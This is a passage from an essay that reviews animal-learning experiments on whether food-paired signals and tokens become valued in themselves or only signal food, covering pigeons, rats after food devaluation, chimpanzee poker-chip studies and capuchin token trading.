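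The second experiment of 2006 made this comparison. In one condition the tray light came mainly from the poorer source, and pigeons that had just earned it moved to the other source, even though the same light came on with every delivery of food. In two further conditions, pecks also produced occasional 2.5-second flashes of green on a key. When the green flashes matched the food ratio and the tray lights reversed it, the pigeons stayed after green and left after the tray light. When the experimenters swapped the two, the pigeons did the opposite.

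Davison and Baum returned to the question in *Stimulus Effects on Local Preference* (2010), using four pigeons and eight conditions. They varied whether a green light depended on pecking or came on by itself, whether pecking turned it off, and whether it came on at the same moment as food. The pigeons shifted their choices less after a green light than after food. The direction of the shift depended entirely on whether the lights followed the food ratio or reversed it, and pairing the light with food did not change the direction. They concluded that such stimuli are better seen as signals of where the next food will be than as things that have become pleasant, at least where they help to predict what comes next.

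These experiments resemble Test 4, because a pigeon that stayed with the poorer source would have earned more lights and less food. The pigeons went for the food. But, as with the keepsakes in the first section, they could have valued the light a little and still left it for something better. The direction of the pulses alone can't rule this out, because such a small value would affect their size instead. It would strengthen the shift towards the source when a light was a good sign for food there and weaken the shift away when it was a bad sign, so pulses towards the source should be larger than pulses away from it.

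The larger pulses after food are also hard to explain on a pure signpost view. If the experimenters chose at random which deliveries to replace with a light, a light from A and a meal from A were equally good evidence that A was the richer source, so food must have had some further effect, perhaps only because it is harder to miss. Baum (2012) argues in *Rethinking Reinforcement* that even food does not strengthen the behaviour it follows. A 2007 finding also suggests this. Delaying the food at one source made the pulses towards the other source larger, although the food there had not changed.

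### What pairing still adds

Boutros (2010), *The discriminative functions of primary and conditional reinforcers*, used similar methods but kept the ratio of food between two keys steady, so that the pigeons had time to learn which key gave more. In the first of its four experiments, pecks sometimes turned on a red light. The pigeons then favoured the key that had just produced the light, whether the red lights followed the food ratio, reversed it or had no relation to it. Pairing did make a difference here, because the effect was larger when the light came with food.

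The steady ratio probably matters because a pigeon that already knows which key is richer learns little from a red light, so any value the light had gained from food would be easier to detect. This is the best evidence in this group of experiments that pairing a signal with food gives it value beyond the information it provides.

But Boutros's later experiments suggest another reason why pigeons stay on the same key. Experimenters often make a bird that switches keys wait before its pecks can earn food again. In Davison and Baum's 2007 experiment, the wait was two seconds. Just after a light or a meal, food is therefore more likely to come from the key the bird is already on, even if both keys are equally likely to produce food in the long run. When a light in Boutros's second experiment showed with 90% reliability where the next food would be, the pigeons went there, even if this meant switching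 keys. When the next food was equally likely to come from either key, the birds stayed, which Boutros attributed to the rules for switching. A light that comes with food may simply make a pigeon more likely to do what it usually does after food. Boutros concluded that the lights signal where food is likely to be, either soon or in the longer run.

The case that secondary rewards gain value is stronger in experiments where the animal has to learn something. In *Marking and bridging versus conditioned reinforcement*, Williams (1991) had four rats choose between two levers. At first, a light might mean that the left lever was correct and a noise that the right one was. The rule reversed each time a rat made ten correct choices in a row. Food came 3, 6 or 12 seconds after a correct choice, which slowed learning, and Williams wanted to know why a tone during this wait speeds it up.

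The tone might help as a conditioned reinforcer. It might also help by marking the choice, since any striking event just after an action could make it easier to remember when the food comes. Or, if the tone lasts through the wait, it might bridge the gap, so that the choice and the food seem to belong together. Marking and bridging should both work even if the tone follows wrong choices as well as right ones, so Williams tested the tone after right choices only and after both.

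| What the rat heard after choosing | Trials needed to learn, compared with silence |
|---|---|
| Tone through the whole wait, after correct choices only | 0.31 |
| Brief tone, after correct choices only | 0.41 |
| Tone through the whole wait, after every choice | 1.05 |
| Brief tone, after every choice | 0.98 |

A tone after correct choices cut the number of trials by about 70%, and a tone after every choice made no difference. One rat died before the end, but the other three showed the same pattern throughout. Williams concluded that the tone had taken on some of the food's power to reinforce.

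A companion study with rats and pigeons, Williams and Dunn's *Substitutability Between Conditioned and Primary Reinforcers in Discrimination Acquisition* (1991), came closer to replacing the food. The researchers left out the food on some correct trials, so the animals could not tell them from errors. When they added a signal previously paired with food to those trials, the animals made fewer errors and learned the rule with fewer food rewards. The same signal did not help if it had not been paired with food. Williams and Dunn called the signal an imperfect substitute for food.

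These results show that a signal paired with food can partly replace food in teaching. The signal can also do more than send an animal back to where it last earned something, because the correct lever could change from one trial to the next. But a rat that wanted only food could learn from the tone in the same way. It would know that food follows the tone, so a tone just after it pressed left during the noise would be early evidence that left was correct. A tone that followed every choice, or one that had never come with food, would give no such evidence. The signpost account can therefore predict every row of the table.

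One finding Williams discusses comes closer to showing a lasting value. Schaal and Branch trained pigeons with delayed food, using either a signal that lasted the whole delay or a brief one at its start. Birds that began with the long signal, which ended as food arrived, later worked almost as well with the brief signal as they had with the long one. Birds that began with the brief signal did much worse with it. The long signal's early contact with food left an effect that further training without such contact did not remove, and Williams called the effect apparently irreversible. But food still came after each delay, so the finding does not pass Test 2. We'd need to know whether the effect survived once the food stopped for good.

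### Giving up food for informative signals

As mentioned in the last section, pigeons and starlings chose an informative option that gave 80% less food, and rats gave up at least 20%. These results look the most like a pass on Test 4. The signals come on only after the choice, so the animal can't use them to get more food.

The algebra from the first section shows how much the birds would have to love the signal to make this worthwhile. Let *q* be the chance of food on the informative option and *r* the chance on the other. The good-news signal comes on only when food is coming, so the informative option is worth *q* × (*f* + *c*) and the other *r* × *f*. A bird that values the signal for itself should choose the informative option only if:

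*c* > *f* × (*r*/*q* − 1)

When the informative option gives 80% less food, *r*/*q* is 5, so *c* must be more than four times *f*. That means the bird would have to value a few seconds of coloured light more than four meals. For rats giving up 20%, *c* would only have to be more than a quarter of *f*, which is easier to believe.

Each piece of news can be worth less if animals value both good and bad news, because they then get news they value on every trial. If the chances of food are 10% and 50%, each piece would have to be worth just over 0.4 of a meal. But bad news alone did not keep pigeons working in the earlier experiments, although *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* reports that it was enough for rats.

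Birds could prefer an option that signals whether food is coming without valuing the signals themselves, if they misjudge how long food takes to get. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that birds ignore the wait after a signal that no food is coming. If so, their preference for the informative option should grow when both options give food equally often and the experimenter makes food rarer on both. With a ten-second wait, the informative option would seem to take ten seconds per meal however rarely it gave food, while the other would take twenty seconds at a 50% chance of food and a hundred at 10%. Roper and Zentall found that pigeons' preference did grow, which is also evidence against the idea that they choose the signals to relieve uncertainty. The delay-reduction hypothesis predicts this growth too.

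Lack of experience is a less likely explanation, because experimenters mix the choices with trials that offer only one option. In *Paradoxical choice*, these made up 40 of the 60 trials in each session, 20 for each option. But if a bird leaves the same waits out of its estimate each time, more practice won't correct the estimate.

*Paradoxical choice* cites studies in which monkeys also gave up water for earlier or clearer signals of how much water was coming. Their preference was accompanied by activity in neurons that researchers associate with primary rewards. This could mean that monkeys find information rewarding in itself, but the same activity would be expected if the signal only raised their estimate of the water to come.

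## Experiments that make the food unwanted after training

In every experiment described so far, the animals still wanted the food, which could explain why they worked for the signal. Test 3 removes this explanation by making the food unwanted. A few experimenters have done this with rats, which usually kept working for the signal. This is stronger evidence than extinction can provide that the signal has value apart from food, but the groups were small, and a stored estimate that the rats had not yet corrected could produce the same behaviour.

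### Working for a cue after its food has caused illness

In this experiment, hungry rats first learn that a cue, such as a light, comes before food. The experimenters then let them eat the food without the cue and inject them with lithium chloride, which makes them sick, until they refuse the food. Finally, the rats get a lever for the first time, and pressing it produces the cue but no food.

Because the illness comes after the cue training, the rats have never seen the light followed by food they dislike. They can work out that the light is now useless only by combining two facts, that it signals sugar and that sugar is now disgusting.

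Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, used this method with sugar water. Rigoli reports that the rats pressed for the cue even after the illness had put them off the sugar. A rat that wanted the cue only as a step towards the sugar should not have pressed for it.

Animals do respond less to a cue in other ways when they no longer want its food. In *Reward Devaluation Attenuates Cue-Evoked Sucrose Seeking*, mice learned over 12 sessions that a clicker meant sugar solution. Some then had unlimited sugar solution in their home cages for several days, while others had unlimited ordinary food. When the clicker sounded again, the mice that had been drinking sugar solution made less effort to visit the port where it used to be delivered. So an animal can lose interest in getting the food but may still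 work for the cue.

*Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (Burke, Franz and colleagues, 2007) describes a repeat of the illness experiment with 11 rats. A 30-second cue came before three flavoured sugar pellets, 16 times per session at first. Later, one group ate the pellets in their home cages and immediately got the injection that made them ill. The other group got the pellets and the injections on different days, so they had the same experience of illness without learning to avoid the pellets. For the test, the experimenters removed the food cup and gave the rats a lever and a chain. One of these produced the cue for one second, after two responses on average, and the other produced a control cue that the rats had little reason to associate with food.

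Over three half-hour sessions, the rats responded more for the food cue than for the control cue (*F*(1, 26) = 4.515, *p* = 0.043). It made no detectable difference whether the pellets had made them ill (*p* > 0.62).

These statistics don't fit the number of rats. The 26 counts the independent pieces of information available for estimating how much rats vary, and 11 rats in two groups provide only nine. Either the paper gives the wrong number of rats or the analysis counted some of them more than once. With nine instead of 26, the same *F* value would give a *p* of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, although a corrected analysis would probably change *F* too.

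The most important result for Test 3 is that illness had no apparent effect, but an effect is easy to miss with small groups. With five or six rats in each group, the illness would have had to reduce responding by nearly two standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The rats could have valued the cue a good deal less after the illness without the experimenters noticing.

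Burke and colleagues ran a second experiment with 24 rats, half of which had damage to the basolateral amygdala, a brain area involved in learning what cues are worth. The 12 undamaged rats again preferred the food cue, and illness again made no detectable difference. The damaged rats learned to go to the food cup when the food cue came on, but worked no harder for that cue than for the control cue. Learning that a cue predicts food is therefore not always enough to make a rat work for the cue.

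The undamaged rats' preference also grew over the three days of testing, although no food came. This is surprising if a cue loses value each time it appears without food. But the experimenters measured preference as the difference between the two kinds of response divided by their total, which would also grow if responding for both cues fell and responding for the control cue fell faster.

### Cues for a flavour and cues for something good

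A rat might work for a cue because the cue reminds it of a particular food, such as banana pellets. Or the cue might produce a general good feeling, which psychologists call affect, without reminding the rat of any specific food. Only the first reason should disappear when the rat stops wanting banana pellets. Burke and colleagues concluded that general affect had kept their rats working after illness made the food unwanted.

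They then tried to create a cue that would recall a flavour without carrying general affect. Their method, transreinforcer blocking, relies on the fact that animals learn little about a new cue if a familiar one already predicts everything that happens. Suppose one light has come before banana pellets and another before grape pellets, and the rat likes both flavours equally. The experimenter then adds a new sound to each light and follows both combinations with banana pellets.

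The rat learns nothing new from the sound added to the banana light, because the light already predicts banana pellets. When a sound is added to the grape light, the food that follows is as good as the rat expected but tastes of banana instead of grape. The rat can therefore learn that this sound predicts banana, but without a surprise in the food's value, the sound gains no general affect.

The temporal-difference rule, which adjusts a stored value by the difference between expected and actual reward, gives this second sound no stored value. If each flavour is worth 1, the grape light predicts 1 and the banana pellets deliver 1, so the error is zero. In the algebra of the four tests, the sound has no *c*, so all its value must come from *p* × *f*, the chance of food multiplied by how much the rat wants it.

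The five rats in this experiment worked more for the flavour sound than for the uninformative one (*F*(1, 14) = 10.385, *p* = 0.006). They worked about as hard for the flavour sound as for a light that had been a normal signal for food. The 14 error degrees of freedom are again too many, but even with the four that five rats should provide, *p* would be about 0.03.

In a 2008 study from the same laboratory, Burke and colleagues damaged rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They reported that these rats pressed normally for an ordinary food cue but not for a cue that recalled only a flavour. Undamaged rats pressed for the flavour cue too, but stopped completely once the experimenters made the food unwanted. Rigoli takes this to mean that rats need the orbitofrontal cortex to seek a cue as a means to food, but not to seek it as an end.

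In the 2008 study, undamaged rats in the same laboratory as the 2007 study stopped pressing for the flavour cue, which shows that rats can use what they have learned about a food when deciding whether to work for its cue. This helps answer a possible objection to the illness experiments. The rats in the 2007 study became ill in their home cages and then worked for the cue in a test chamber, so perhaps they didn't connect the two.

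The sizes of these effects are harder to reconcile. An ordinary food cue should be worth *c* + *p* × *f*. Making the food unwanted should remove *p* × *f* and leave *c*, so the rats should have worked less for the cue. They appeared to work just as hard, as if *p* × *f* had added nothing. A flavour cue has only *p* × *f*, so rats should work less for it than for an ordinary cue, but they appeared to work equally hard for both, as if *c* had added nothing.

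Both results could be correct if rats press at about the same rate for anything that has some value. In that case, pressing shows whether a cue has value but not how much. Alternatively, both experiments may have missed real differences because they used so few rats. Either way, we can't use these experiments to estimate how much of an ordinary cue's value is independent of the food.

They also don't rule out that *c* is zero. The illness put the rats off one kind of pellet, but the experimenters kept them at 85% of their normal weight, so they would presumably have eaten something else. If the cue made them expect food of some kind, it was still worth working for, as a token that buys both food and water would be. A test with rats that had eaten their fill of several foods would be more convincing.

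These uncertainties affect other research because neuroscientists use pressing for a cue to measure the cue's own value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* justifies this on the grounds that making the food unwanted doesn't normally reduce the pressing. But when rats press for a flavour cue, making the food unwanted does reduce it. González and colleagues point out that researchers rely on this kind of test even though few experiments have studied what the animals are learning.

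### Cues that never came before food

A cue can also get its value from another cue. Rigoli describes an experiment by Rescorla in which animals first learned that a light meant food. They then heard a tone before the light, with no food. When Rescorla later made the food unwanted, the animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone.

This seems odd, because the tone had only ever led to the light. It makes more sense if the animals had stored a value for the tone while the light still signalled something good. Nothing afterwards gave them a reason to change it. Their response to the light seems to have depended more on how much they valued the food at the time.

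Experiments with electric shocks gave a similar result. Rats learned that one cue was followed by a shock and that a second cue was followed by the first. The experimenters then presented the first cue without shocks until the rats stopped reacting to it, but the rats still reacted to the second.

Rigoli concludes that the tone in Rescorla's experiment had become an end, with a value fully independent of the food. But the animals only reacted to the tone and didn't have to do anything to get it. They might have learned to connect the tone directly with the reaction they had when the light followed it, which would be closer to a habit than to wanting the tone. Rigoli acknowledges that researchers haven't yet tested whether animals will work for a second-order cue like this once the food is unwanted.

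In the experiments by Sharpe and colleagues, rats that still wanted the food worked about as hard for a second-order cue as for the cue that signalled food directly. Rats in another group wouldn't work for a noise that had been paired with a tone before the tone signalled pellets, although they went to the food port when they heard the noise. The two groups, of 15 and 22 rats, had the same 12 pairings of noise and tone.

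In the illness experiments, rats worked for a cue even though it led to food they no longer wanted, but here they wouldn't work for a cue even though they seemed to know it led to food they did want. In both cases, their willingness to work depended on whether the cue had been paired with something good when they learned about it.

The rats that worked for a flavour cue don't fit this pattern as well, since they seem to have worked for it only because of the food it predicted. The flavour cue came directly before food, whereas the noise was two steps away, and rats deciding whether to press a lever may not think that far ahead. The noise may also have had a small value that the test didn't detect, since the rats didn't press much for it and had only 12 pairings in training.

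### Sign-tracking rats and longer training

More training often makes an action less sensitive to whether the animal still wants the reward, because the action becomes a habit. Rigoli suggests that long training might also make conditioned reinforcers less sensitive in the same way, but notes that this is untested. The closest evidence comes from sign-trackers, animals that approach and handle the signal for food instead of going to where the food arrives.

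Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, trained 48 rats with a lever that slid into the cage for ten seconds. When the lever retracted, the rat received two food pellets, whether or not it had touched the lever. After five sessions, 19 rats were sign-trackers, which went mainly to the lever, 15 were goal-trackers, which went mainly to the food cup, and the other 14 did some of both.

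Each rat then had two tests, each after an hour to fill up on either the pellets or ordinary chow, with one test for each food. In each test, the lever appeared ten times without food. The experimenters repeated the tests after 17 sessions of training.

After five sessions, the sign-trackers handled the lever just as much when they were full of pellets as when they were full of chow. After 17 sessions, they handled it less when full of pellets (*p* = 0.035). Longer training had made them more sensitive to whether they wanted the food, whereas we would expect a growing habit to make them less sensitive. The goal-trackers responded less when full of pellets at both stages, even though many of them had started paying more attention to the lever by session 17.

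In a second experiment, 38 different rats had 17 sessions of training and then learned to associate the pellets with illness. The sign-trackers still approached as much as sign-trackers whose pellets had not been paired with illness, but the pairing made the rats that were not sign-trackers approach less. The sign-trackers refused the pellets both at home and in the test chamber, so they had learned to dislike them.

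Keefer and colleagues suggest that the two methods differ in what the rat has to infer. A rat that has just filled up on pellets is still full during the test, but a rat that became ill earlier, in another place, feels fine by then and has to infer that the lever now leads to food it doesn't want. If sign-trackers are poor at making this inference, they may keep approaching the lever without valuing it for itself.

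The same could be true of the rats that worked for a cue after illness in the experiments by Parkinson, Burke and their co-workers. To find out, an experimenter could sort rats into sign-trackers and goal-trackers before making the food unwanted, then see which rats would press a new lever for the cue. If only the sign-trackers pressed it, the group average would be misleading.

The sign-tracking results have limits. Handling a lever that appears by itself may be an automatic response, like a pigeon pecking at a lit key, and differs from doing something new to make the lever appear. Results also conflict between laboratories. Some studies found that sign-trackers respond less after illness, while others found that they don't respond less when full, even after long training.

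### An acquired reward or an uncorrected estimate

Rigoli argues that the illness experiments prove that a cue can become a reward in its own right. The rats pressed for the cue when they didn't want the food, so the cue must have had a value of its own. On Rigoli's account, conditioning gives the cue a cached value, which later enters the reward function when the animal is deciding what to do.

The experiments support the first step better than the second, because a temporal-difference learner whose reward function assigned zero reward to the cue would also press until it corrected its outdated value estimate.

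Rigoli considers the objection that cached values can't enter the reward function by definition, and replies that this is too strict, because anyone who accepts that a reward function can be learned has to be open to the possibility that learned values can enter it. This is a reasonable answer to someone who rules out the idea in advance, but it gives no reason to prefer the idea to the simpler explanation that the cached value is enough.

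Rigoli's account is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the preconditioning experiment. If the tone had entered the rats' reward function after being paired with pellets, the rats should have worked for the noise, which they had already learned led to the tone. They didn't, but they didn't work for the noise to get pellets either, and pellets are certainly a reward. So the result doesn't show that the tone had failed to become an end. It suggests that rats in this kind of test don't plan more than one step ahead, which makes it risky to use their pressing as evidence about what they would count as an end when planning.

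A better way to separate the two explanations would be to give the rats a lot of experience with the cue after making the food unwanted. Consider two learners that both start with a value of 1 for the cue and correct a tenth of their error each time. The first has only a cached estimate of what the food is worth. The second also gets a reward of 0.3 from the cue itself. If the food is now worth nothing, their values change as follows:

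| Times the cue has come before unwanted food | Cached estimate only | Cue also rewarding in itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The two learners are identical immediately after devaluation, when experimenters usually run the test, but after 50 presentations only the second would still have much reason to press.

The food should continue to follow the cue during this stage, so that the rats don't learn that the cue no longer predicts it. Feeding the rats until they are full would also be better than making them ill, because repeatedly pairing the cue with a disgusting food could make the cue unpleasant, which might hide any value it had gained. The experimenter would then introduce the lever while the rats were still full, and compare how much they pressed it for the cue with how much they pressed it for a control cue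 that had appeared just as often.

Rigoli's review describes no experiment that made the food unwanted after training. The closest in the work of Burke and colleagues is the three sessions in which rats kept earning the cue without food. But those rats could learn that food no longer followed the cue while they were learning what the lever did, and the sessions may have been too short for their pressing to become steady.

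If rats kept pressing more for the cue after this extra training, their behaviour would be hard to explain as an uncorrected estimate. If they stopped, Rigoli could still say that the cue had been valued for itself for a while, because his account allows acquired rewards to lose their power when no primary reward follows. The number in the reward function would then fall with experience, as a cached value does, so measuring only how long rats kept pressing could not distinguish the two.

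## Token economies in primates and people

Unlike the lights and tones that the rats in the last section could turn on, tokens can be kept. An animal that has earned a poker chip can hoard it, play with it, give it away or refuse to spend it, and some of these would suggest that it has come to want the chip itself. But animals have generally spent their tokens when they could and lost interest in tokens that bought nothing. In the oddest cases, animals keep handing over worthless objects, which would be strange if they valued the objects themselves.

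### How a token system works

Allen and Kupfer, in *Token Reinforcement*, divide a token system into three schedules. The token-production schedule sets what the subject must do to earn a token. The exchange-production schedule sets what must happen before the subject can trade tokens, and the token-exchange schedule sets the backup reinforcer that tokens can be traded for. Animals also need to know when they can trade tokens for food, so the version in *Second-order schedules of token reinforcement* includes a signal that comes on at those times.

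Hackenberg's lecture *Token reinforcement* (2018) describes pigeons that earned a token for every 50 pecks and could spend their tokens only after collecting one, two, four or eight. If each token buys one helping of grain, every helping takes 50 pecks. But the bird has to make 50 pecks before it eats when it needs one token, and 400 when it needs eight.

Hackenberg contrasts this with an arrangement in which tokens pile up in the same way but the whole pile buys only one reward. A growing pile then means only that food is getting closer, whereas in a true token system it also means there will be more food. An animal that works hard to build up a pile may be responding to either fact, without caring about the tokens themselves.

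### Chimpanzees and poker chips

John Wolfe published the first major study of tokens in 1936, and Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947) retold it for the public. At Yale, Wolfe taught six young chimpanzees to put white poker chips into a vending machine that delivered a grape for each chip. He also scattered brass slugs, which fitted the slot but bought nothing. The chimpanzees grabbed both at first but were ignoring the slugs within a few days.

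Wolfe then introduced a machine with a weighted handle. The chimpanzees lifted heavy weights to earn chips they could spend later, but they did no work when the machine contained worthless slugs. The chips' appeal therefore came from the grapes rather than from the fun of collecting small round objects, although the experiment doesn't show whether that appeal would have lasted if the grapes had stopped.

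The chips were almost as effective as food. According to De Petrillo, Caroli and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary origins of money categorization and exchange*, three of Wolfe's chimpanzees lifted weights about equally well for either reward, and a fourth did better for food. In 1937 Cowles used tokens to teach two chimpanzees a discrimination task. Both learned quickly with either reward, but one did better overall with food. If the chimpanzees had valued the chips for themselves as well as for the grapes they could get with them, we might have expected them to work harder for chips than for food. However, the experiments with unwanted food suggested that effort can be a crude measure of how much an animal values something.

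The chimpanzees differed in how they treated chips they couldn't yet spend. Velt worked hard if he could spend each chip immediately, but stopped when he had to wait an hour. Two others, Moos and Bimba, worked for chips they couldn't spend until the next day. In one ten-minute session, Moos earned 185 chips by lifting an eighteen-pound handle.

Each chip was worth a grape, and Moos brushed his chips onto the floor without picking them up so that he could get back to the handle. His pile looks like a miser's hoard, and Natural History called him and Bimba "money-mad". But unlike Mill's miser, who goes on wanting money however much he has, Moos worked much less for chips when he already had some. When Wolfe gave him 30 chips before he started, he lifted the handle only 13 times, compared with at least 100 times in almost every session that he began with none. Wolfe repeated the test several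 times with the same result. The gift can't fully explain the drop, because if Moos had simply been aiming for a hundred chips, he would still have needed 70.

Wolfe also tested whether the chimpanzees' choice of chips depended on what they needed, as described in *Generalized conditioned reinforcement with pigeons in a token economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014). Three chimpanzees went 16 hours without food or without water, switching every two days, and then chose between chips for peanuts and chips for water. All three generally chose the chips for whatever they lacked. The effect was stronger in other chimpanzees that had gone 24 hours without one and had just had their fill of the other.

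This resembles Test 3, in which the animal no longer wants what the signal leads to. The choice clearly depended on the backup reinforcer. But it can't tell us whether the chips also had some value of their own. Suppose each kind of chip is worth *c* apart from what it buys. For a thirsty chimpanzee, the choice is then between:

*c* + *p* × (want for water) and *c* + *p* × (want for peanuts)

The two *c*s cancel out, so the chimpanzee should choose the water chip whether *c* is zero or large. A better test would offer a chimpanzee that wanted no peanuts a choice between a peanut chip and a brass slug.

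The result is also consistent with the experiments in which rats worked for a cue after the food it signaled had made them ill. In those experiments, the cue had never led to food the rats disliked. The chimpanzees, however, switched between hunger and thirst every two days, which gave them a chance to learn what each kind of chip was worth in each state.

Some chips bought a ride home on the experimenter's back, and a few chimpanzees never used them. According to a magazine account, a chimpanzee called Bula was buying grapes when Wolfe put a white rat on the floor beside her. She grabbed a ride chip, put it in the slot by the door and jumped onto his back. Another time, she bought a ride when she heard her friend crying in the living quarters. In both stories, Bula ignored the ride chips until she had a reason to leave.

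From 1956 to 1958, Kelleher ran a series of experiments on how reinforcement schedules affected chimpanzees' work. In *Fixed-ratio schedules of conditioned reinforcement with chimpanzees* (1958), he varied the number of responses needed to earn each chip but kept the number of chips needed for an exchange the same. After eating, the chimpanzees paused for a long time, then pressed quickly and steadily until the next exchange.

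A chimpanzee with no chips is as far as it can be from its next meal. Gollub's pigeons were in the same position during the first light of a long chain, and they too stopped responding. If the chimpanzees had wanted chips for their own sake, they should have worked promptly for the first one. But animals working directly for food under a fixed ratio also pause after eating, so some of the chimpanzees' delay may have had nothing to do with chips.

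Some writers took Wolfe's work as evidence that chimpanzees understood the chips as symbols. Skinner replied by training a rat to do something similar, as he recalled in *Cumulative Record*. Other researchers later trained rats to press levers for marbles that they could exchange for food. Trading tokens therefore doesn't require an ape's intelligence, but a rat, like a chimpanzee, could value a token for itself or only for the food it brings.

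### Monkeys that trade worthless things

A monkey that trades a token gives it up, so its willingness to trade is poor evidence that it values the token for itself. This applies to Trader, a capuchin at the San Diego zoo that used to offer visitors straw, stones and bits of wood in return for peanuts. In the 1930s, Carpenter and Locke taught him that chips of different colours bought different foods. He continued to hand over chips for bread, which he wouldn't eat, and sometimes chips that bought nothing, usually after he had eaten plenty of his favourite food.

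Natural History suggested that Trader liked making a deal for its own sake. If so, he had come to value trading in itself, but not the chips. A more ordinary explanation is that zoo visitors had often given him things in exchange for rubbish, so anything seemed worth offering. He also threw a tantrum when the experimenter kept accepting his offerings without giving him anything back, which suggests that he still expected to get something.

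De Petrillo and colleagues studied this more systematically with six capuchins. Every 15 seconds, an experimenter held out a hand and asked for a token. The tokens had bought food in earlier studies, but the experimenter now gave nothing in return. The monkeys took between 4 and 26 sessions to meet the criterion for stopping, by which point one had handed over 36 tokens and another 347.

In the simple model from the first section, each unrewarded exchange removes a tenth of the remaining expectation, so only about 2% would be left after 36 exchanges. Most of the monkeys continued for much longer. They had been rewarded for exchanging these tokens in several earlier studies, and a new session may have raised their expectation again. The outstretched hand also gave them a reason to continue, regardless of how they valued the token.

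The researchers then scattered 40 objects on the floor: ten each of two kinds of token that bought food, ten old tokens that no longer did, and ten objects that had never bought anything. The monkeys handed over the useful tokens first. They exchanged about as few old tokens as objects that had never bought anything (*p* = 0.063 for the difference), and they were slower to hand over the old tokens in eight of the ten sessions.

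A monkey might be slow to hand over the old tokens because it had grown fond of them, or because it had just learned that they bought nothing. Nobody had asked the monkeys for the other objects before, but over the ten sessions they became slower to hand over those too. They may have traded worthless things partly because the experimenter kept asking after the 20 useful tokens had run out.

The same researchers reversed the trade, giving each capuchin some food and asking for it back in exchange for a token. The monkey could then trade the token for a small piece of peanut or raisin. When the monkeys had to give up a food they liked moderately, only one of the six did so, in 6 of its 60 trials. After practising swapping one food for another, all six gave up a food they hardly liked in more than 80% of trials. They still almost never gave up the moderately liked food. Across all these tests,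 the monkey ate the food in about 92% of the failed trials.

This comparison is useful because the token bought something the monkeys liked better than the food in their hands. The swap should have been worthwhile even if they valued the token only as a means of getting it, and any value the token had of its own would have made the swap more attractive. The monkeys probably found it hard to hold food without eating it, but we can at least say that the token had too little appeal to overcome this.

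When the capuchins could exchange unwanted food for an object that bought nothing, two never did and two did so in only four and six of 60 trials. The fifth, Sandokan, did so in a third of trials. But the food Sandokan gave up was fresh ginger, which it had ranked last in a preference test, so this would be a very weak pass on Test 4. Sandokan had also just had many sessions of practice in giving up food for a token that did buy something. (The sixth monkey had died by then.)

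Another experiment seems at first to provide better evidence. Two monkeys could get food by putting tokens into either of two slots. One slot kept the tokens, and the other dropped them into a bin where the monkeys could retrieve them. When both slots required the same number of responses for food, both monkeys preferred the one that returned their tokens. They still preferred it when it required three times as many responses as the other, but switched when it required six times as many.

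The monkeys may have paid to get their tokens back because they could spend them again, just as people would pay extra to use a shop that gave them their money back. To find out whether the monkeys wanted the tokens for themselves, the experimenter would have to return tokens that they could hold but never use again.

### Judging what a token is worth

Chimpanzees can judge quantities of tokens fairly well. In *Numerical judgments by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) in a token economy*, four chimpanzees chose the larger of two sets containing one to five items. They succeeded even when the experimenter dropped the tokens one at a time into containers they couldn't see into.

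Capuchins seem to find it harder to wait for tokens than for food. In a task where a reward grew for as long as they left it alone, they accumulated more food than tokens. They also had a stronger preference for a larger, later reward when choosing between amounts of food than between amounts of tokens. This may be because a token is a weaker reminder of how much they stand to gain.

Capuchins can assign consistent values to tokens. In *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, five monkeys learned to associate three tokens with three foods they liked to different degrees. The relative values implied by their choices multiplied consistently. For example, if a monkey treats one A as worth two Bs and one B as worth three Cs, it should treat one A as worth six Cs. This suggests the monkeys had a stable scale of value, but their choices could follow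 the same pattern if they liked the tokens for themselves.

Monkeys can also learn what a token is worth without trading it themselves. Bevacqua, Cerasti and colleagues (2013), in *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward*, had two macaques watch a person exchange tokens, only one of which could be exchanged for apple, and eat the apple. With three tokens, each monkey picked the valuable one on its first try in 52% of sessions, compared with 33% expected from guessing. With two tokens, one monkey did so in 68% of sessions and the other in 80%, compared with 50% from guessing.

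The macaques had seen the person exchange the valuable token more often than the others in most of these sessions, so familiarity may have helped. If they did learn from the apple, they learned the token's value without ever eating anything in exchange for it. That is easier to explain if they saw the token as a way to get apple than if it could gain value only by being paired with food they ate themselves.

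The effort of spending a token also affects whether chimpanzees trade it. In *Captive chimpanzee foraging in a social setting* (Hopper, Kurtycz and colleagues, 2015), six zoo chimpanzees could exchange pieces of plastic pipe for carrot on the spot or carry them at least ten metres to exchange them for grapes. Once they were all proficient, they bought more grapes than carrot. They sometimes carried several tokens at once to save trips, and sometimes took tokens from one another. When both foods required a journey, they were less likely to trade at all. Because the tokens could be exchanged for grapes, stealing them doesn't show that the chimpanzees valued the pipe for itself.

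Researchers have also tested what birds do with tokens they can't spend. Horn, Zewald and colleagues (2021), in *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies*, trained seven crows and four magpies to trade tokens for food, then blocked their access to the experimenter. A bird in the next compartment could still trade, but the birds rarely tried to pass it tokens, and did so no more often than in the control conditions.

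Horn and colleagues think it more likely that the animals didn't fully understand the tokens' value than that they wanted to keep them. In an earlier study, ravens and crows learned to distinguish between tokens that earned a reward for themselves, for a partner or for nobody. They also gave very few tokens to a partner, in a pattern that suggested limited understanding. African grey parrots did give tokens to a partner that could use them.

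Wild long-tailed macaques around the Uluwatu Temple in Bali steal inedible objects from visitors and return them in exchange for food. Success at stealing and bartering varies with age, which suggests that the monkeys learn from experience. The food that older monkeys accept or refuse is related to how much people value the stolen object.

These macaques sometimes hold on to somebody's property and turn down food, but they give the object back for enough food, or for food they like better, as we'd expect from animals that were bargaining. Their refusal might look like a preference for the object, but to pass Test 4 they would have to go on refusing whatever anyone offered.

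### Tokens that buy several things

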